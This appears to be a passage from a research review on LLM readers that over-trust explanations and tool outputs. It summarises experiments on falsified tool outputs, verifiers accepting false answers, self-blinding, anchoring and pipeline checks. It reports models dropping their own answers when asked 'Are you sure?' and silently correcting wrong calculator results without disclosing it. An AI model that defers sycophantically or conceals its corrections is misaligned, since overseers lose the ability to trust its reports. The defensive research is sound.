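For the first three problems, the repaired wording reversed all 90 verdicts. The verifiers had accepted the false answers because they could see only the tool's output, which agreed with those answers.

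The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added facts, because the repaired wording also contained instructions. For the search limit, the original wording said the model could tell the user that the term was absent, while the repaired wording instructed it not to.

The question verifiers were asked also affected their verdicts. Jeffries took 46 false answers that models had written from the original wording. When verifiers saw only the tool's output, they accepted 96% of these answers when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. When they were also given the missing facts, they accepted 61% and 0%, respectively. A verifier asked only whether the output supports an answer may reasonably ignore other facts, so a check should supply the missing facts and ask whether the answer is correct.

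Labels hardly reduced confusion between the numbering systems. When users asked for a scan number that the output didn't contain, most answers gave the document number instead, even when it was labeled. Almost every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item, so the mistake produced no error message. Jeffries recommends that the software enforce the distinction between document and scan numbers.

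The most laborious part of this remedy is comparing each tool's output with what its code does. Coding agents can do some of this work. Using an audit prompt from Jeffries, they found both of the defects still present in the archive's system and twelve others. Jeffries knew the original defects when writing the prompt, but agents using it also found similar problems in two unrelated open-source systems, OpenClaw and Hermes.

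A search tool's code contains its limits, so a developer can print them. An NLA has no record of which details it invented, so it can't label them in the same way. A developer could still give the reader general error rates.

### Answering before the explanation arrives

When the reader has good evidence but follows a bad explanation anyway, the simplest remedy is to get its answer before it sees the explanation. Telling the reader to ignore the explanation takes less work, but the warnings described earlier had mixed results. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) shows that a model told to ignore information can behave quite differently from one that never saw it.

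Two models answered 65 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds, between a model's answer with this information and its answer without it.

| Instruction when race and gender were present | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
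| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, even the one in the last row, where the prompt contained the blind version of the case but the original was still in the conversation. The instructions partly reduced the models' preference for particular groups, and the last one left no detectable preference. An instruction can therefore reduce the average bias while making individual decisions less like blind ones.

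Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. This makes a blind answer possible, but the models used the tool in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. Qwen also left gendered pronouns in most of its questions to the copy. When the models received a properly blind answer, they mostly deferred to it but sometimes overrode it. A developer should therefore not rely on the reader to blind itself to an explanation. The software can easily get a blind answer by making the first call before it adds the explanation to the prompt.

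In these decisions, the blind answer was the target because race and gender should not have mattered. But an explanation may contain useful information, so a reader's blind answer is only a starting point. Showing the reader its blind answer later can reduce deference to the explanation, as it did for Gemma in the experiment on city latitudes.

Besides requiring an extra call, this remedy may lead a reader to give its own answer too much weight, which does harm when the explainer is more accurate. If an earlier judgement shouldn't count at all, like the random scores in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, it is better to withhold it.

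### Going back to the source data

A reader can answer blind only if it has the evidence. Data analysis agents often start with only a tool's output, but they can inspect the underlying data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces a benchmark, ToxicBench, to test whether they do.

The agents answer questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program falsifies the tool's output before the agent sees it but leaves the tables intact. In one example, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the falsified output gives that amount for Store A. The agent could find the error by reading the table's rows, but not by checking whether the amount is plausible.

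Tao and Yin ran a GPT model on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks (software packages for building agents). The last column is calculated from their published rates.

| Framework | Success with true outputs | Success with falsified outputs | Runs in which the agent gave the false answer without noticing a problem or checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39% |
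| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 23% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, and unchecked false answers account for nearly all of the drop. These figures include the 14% to 26% of runs that never made a tool call that the program altered, so the effect on agents that received a falsified output was larger.

The researchers then tried adding a second stage, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph on the same tasks.

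| Procedure | Success with true outputs | Success with falsified outputs | Average time with falsified outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Second attempt that never sees the first answer | 99% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Check of the first answer | 92% | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Check of the first answer, with a list of common errors | 98% | 97% | 40 seconds |

The checker did worse than the fresh attempt, but the experiment can't show that this was because the first answer anchored it. The program falsified only one output per run, so later tool calls could return true data. The fresh attempt therefore usually ran on true data, and it did about as well as an ordinary run on such data. In a follow-up on 16 tasks, 12 of the runs with a fresh second attempt received a falsified output, but only one received it during the second attempt.

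The checker could also get true data, so access to true data doesn't explain why it scored lower than the fresh attempt. But it also had different instructions, and it scored only 92% when nothing was false. It gave the false answer in only about 1% of the runs with a falsified output, so anchoring can explain little of the gap. The automatic scoring also seems to have marked the checker too low. When people graded 20 tasks, its score rose from 80% to 100%, the same as the fresh attempt's.

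Tao and Yin also ran a more controlled test, with 24 calculations on public data about penguins, cars and bicycle rentals. In the first stage, the agent received a false result and gave a wrong answer every time. In the second stage, it either started again from the question alone or reviewed the full record of the first stage, including the wrong answer. Either way, it received a new result, which was either true or false. The researchers ran each combination twice.

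| Second stage | Correct with a true result | Correct with a false result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Review of the first stage | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The results depended on the new evidence, and seeing the wrong answer had almost no effect on them. In the one failed review, the reviewer ran out of steps without adopting the false number. But these were simple calculations in which a true result settled the question. An earlier answer could have more influence when the evidence needs interpretation, as an X-ray does.

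Even when the new result was false, the agent could have found the truth because the rows and other calculations remained correct. For instance, it could have checked an average by dividing the sum by the count. Reviewers with a true result successfully ran an alternative calculation in 10 of 48 runs, but no reviewer with a false result did. Perhaps reviewers looked further when the new result contradicted the old one, but treated two matching results as conclusive even though both came from the same faulty tool.

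A similar problem appeared when the program could falsify several outputs in a run. Agents gave the false answer after a relevant check in 101 of 1,572 runs, and in 78 of those runs every check had also returned false data. A useful check therefore takes a different route to the evidence. But all the routes in ToxicBench led to the same tables, so no check could have found an error in the tables themselves.

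Going back to the data addresses both omissions and false claims, but it roughly doubled the running time. It also isn't possible for a reader that has only an NLA description and can't interpret the activation it describes.

### Changing how the reader weighs an explanation

Prompting a model to think differently is easy, but the results are weak. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), more reasoning did not reduce anchoring. An instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the average effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

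Another possible remedy is to ask the model for several estimates, each with a weight, and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this on anchoring and several other biases. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed a predicted difference, and only one difference, an increase in error, was large enough to matter by the study's own standard. In a later experiment on probability problems, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

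There is little evidence that training solves the problem. Of the methods described earlier, fine-tuning and DoLa had little effect on anchoring in Huang and colleagues' tests, and MedScope-4B's training on edited medical images did not carry over to real ones. Switching off the attention heads that carry a user's opinion worked better, but would presumably also block helpful opinions.

If the reader's probabilities are available, a developer could instead correct its answers afterwards. Let L₀ be the reader's log-odds from the evidence alone and L₁ its log-odds once it has the explanation. The corrected log-odds are

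L = L₀ + k(L₁ − L₀)

where k is the share of the shift to keep, estimated from labelled cases. In the worked example from the second section, the reader starts at 1.73, and a conflicting explanation should lower this by 1.10. Suppose it lowers it by 2.75, to −1.02, so the reader switches. With k = 0.4, the corrected value is 0.63, and the reader keeps its answer with a confidence of 65%.

This is only an illustration, and a value of k that suits one kind of case may not suit another. The correction also treats good and bad explanations alike, so it could fix a general tendency to defer too much but couldn't help the reader recognise which explanations are wrong.

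Tests of such remedies need informative anchors as well as irrelevant ones, because a reader that ignored every earlier number would do perfectly on irrelevant anchors but would also lose useful advice. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and places them in different parts of the prompt. Jhang's own experiment presents the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source, and measures its influence with

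anchoring index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the anchor has no influence and 1 if the model adopts it completely. For example, if anchors of 600 and 1,350 lead to estimates of 800 and 1,000, the index is 0.28. Ideally, a remedy would lower the index when the anchor is a random number and leave it unchanged when the anchor comes from a reliable source and provides new information.

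The questions must also be neither too easy nor impossible. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B had a median index of 0 on general knowledge questions, where it gave the answer it knew. On questions about invented quantities, the median was 0.90 to 1.01, but the anchor was the only information available, so using it was arguably rational. Neither kind of question can show whether a remedy helps a reader that has some evidence but is unsure what it means.

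### A procedure for a pipeline

The steps below combine the best-supported remedies. Their evidence comes from separate experiments, so it is unclear how well the steps work together.

1. *Answer blind first.* Run the reader on the evidence alone and save its answer and confidence. Use a separate call, because the models that Christian and Mazor told to answer as if they lacked some information did not reproduce their blind answers.

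2. *Reveal the explanation.* Show it together with the blind answer and any known limits of the tool, since stating those limits reversed 90 of 90 verdicts in the experiment by Jeffries. Word the request neutrally. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that simply asking "Are you sure?" often made Claude abandon its own price for a suggested one, even an implausible one. ChatGPT was more cautious.

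3. *Return to the source on conflict.* If the blind answer and the explanation disagree, get new evidence by a different route, because repeating a faulty query produced 0 correct answers out of 48 in the test by Tao and Yin. If there is no other route, follow the explanation only if its accuracy in similar conflicts is higher than that of the reader's blind answers. Check some agreements as well, since the reader and the explainer may share mistakes.

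4. *Record flips.* Save the answers from before and after the explanation, and once the truth is known, count the harmful and helpful flips. Compare the answers themselves instead of searching the transcript for signs of checking. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models a calculator that was sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, received 5 as the product of 2 and 3, then continued with 6 without comment. Depending on the model, such silent corrections made up 10% to 85% of the cases in which the researchers could trace what happened to the false value. A program that looked for repeated calculations would have recorded no check in any of them.

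The software should start the check in step 3, because models don't do so consistently. In tests by Adeniji and colleagues, several models rechecked the calculator on arithmetic problems, but no model did on chemistry problems.

The first two steps take two calls per case, and a conflict adds at least one more. In the worked example with independent errors, conflicts make up 32.5% of cases, so the procedure would need about 2.3 calls per case instead of one, plus any calls used to check agreements.
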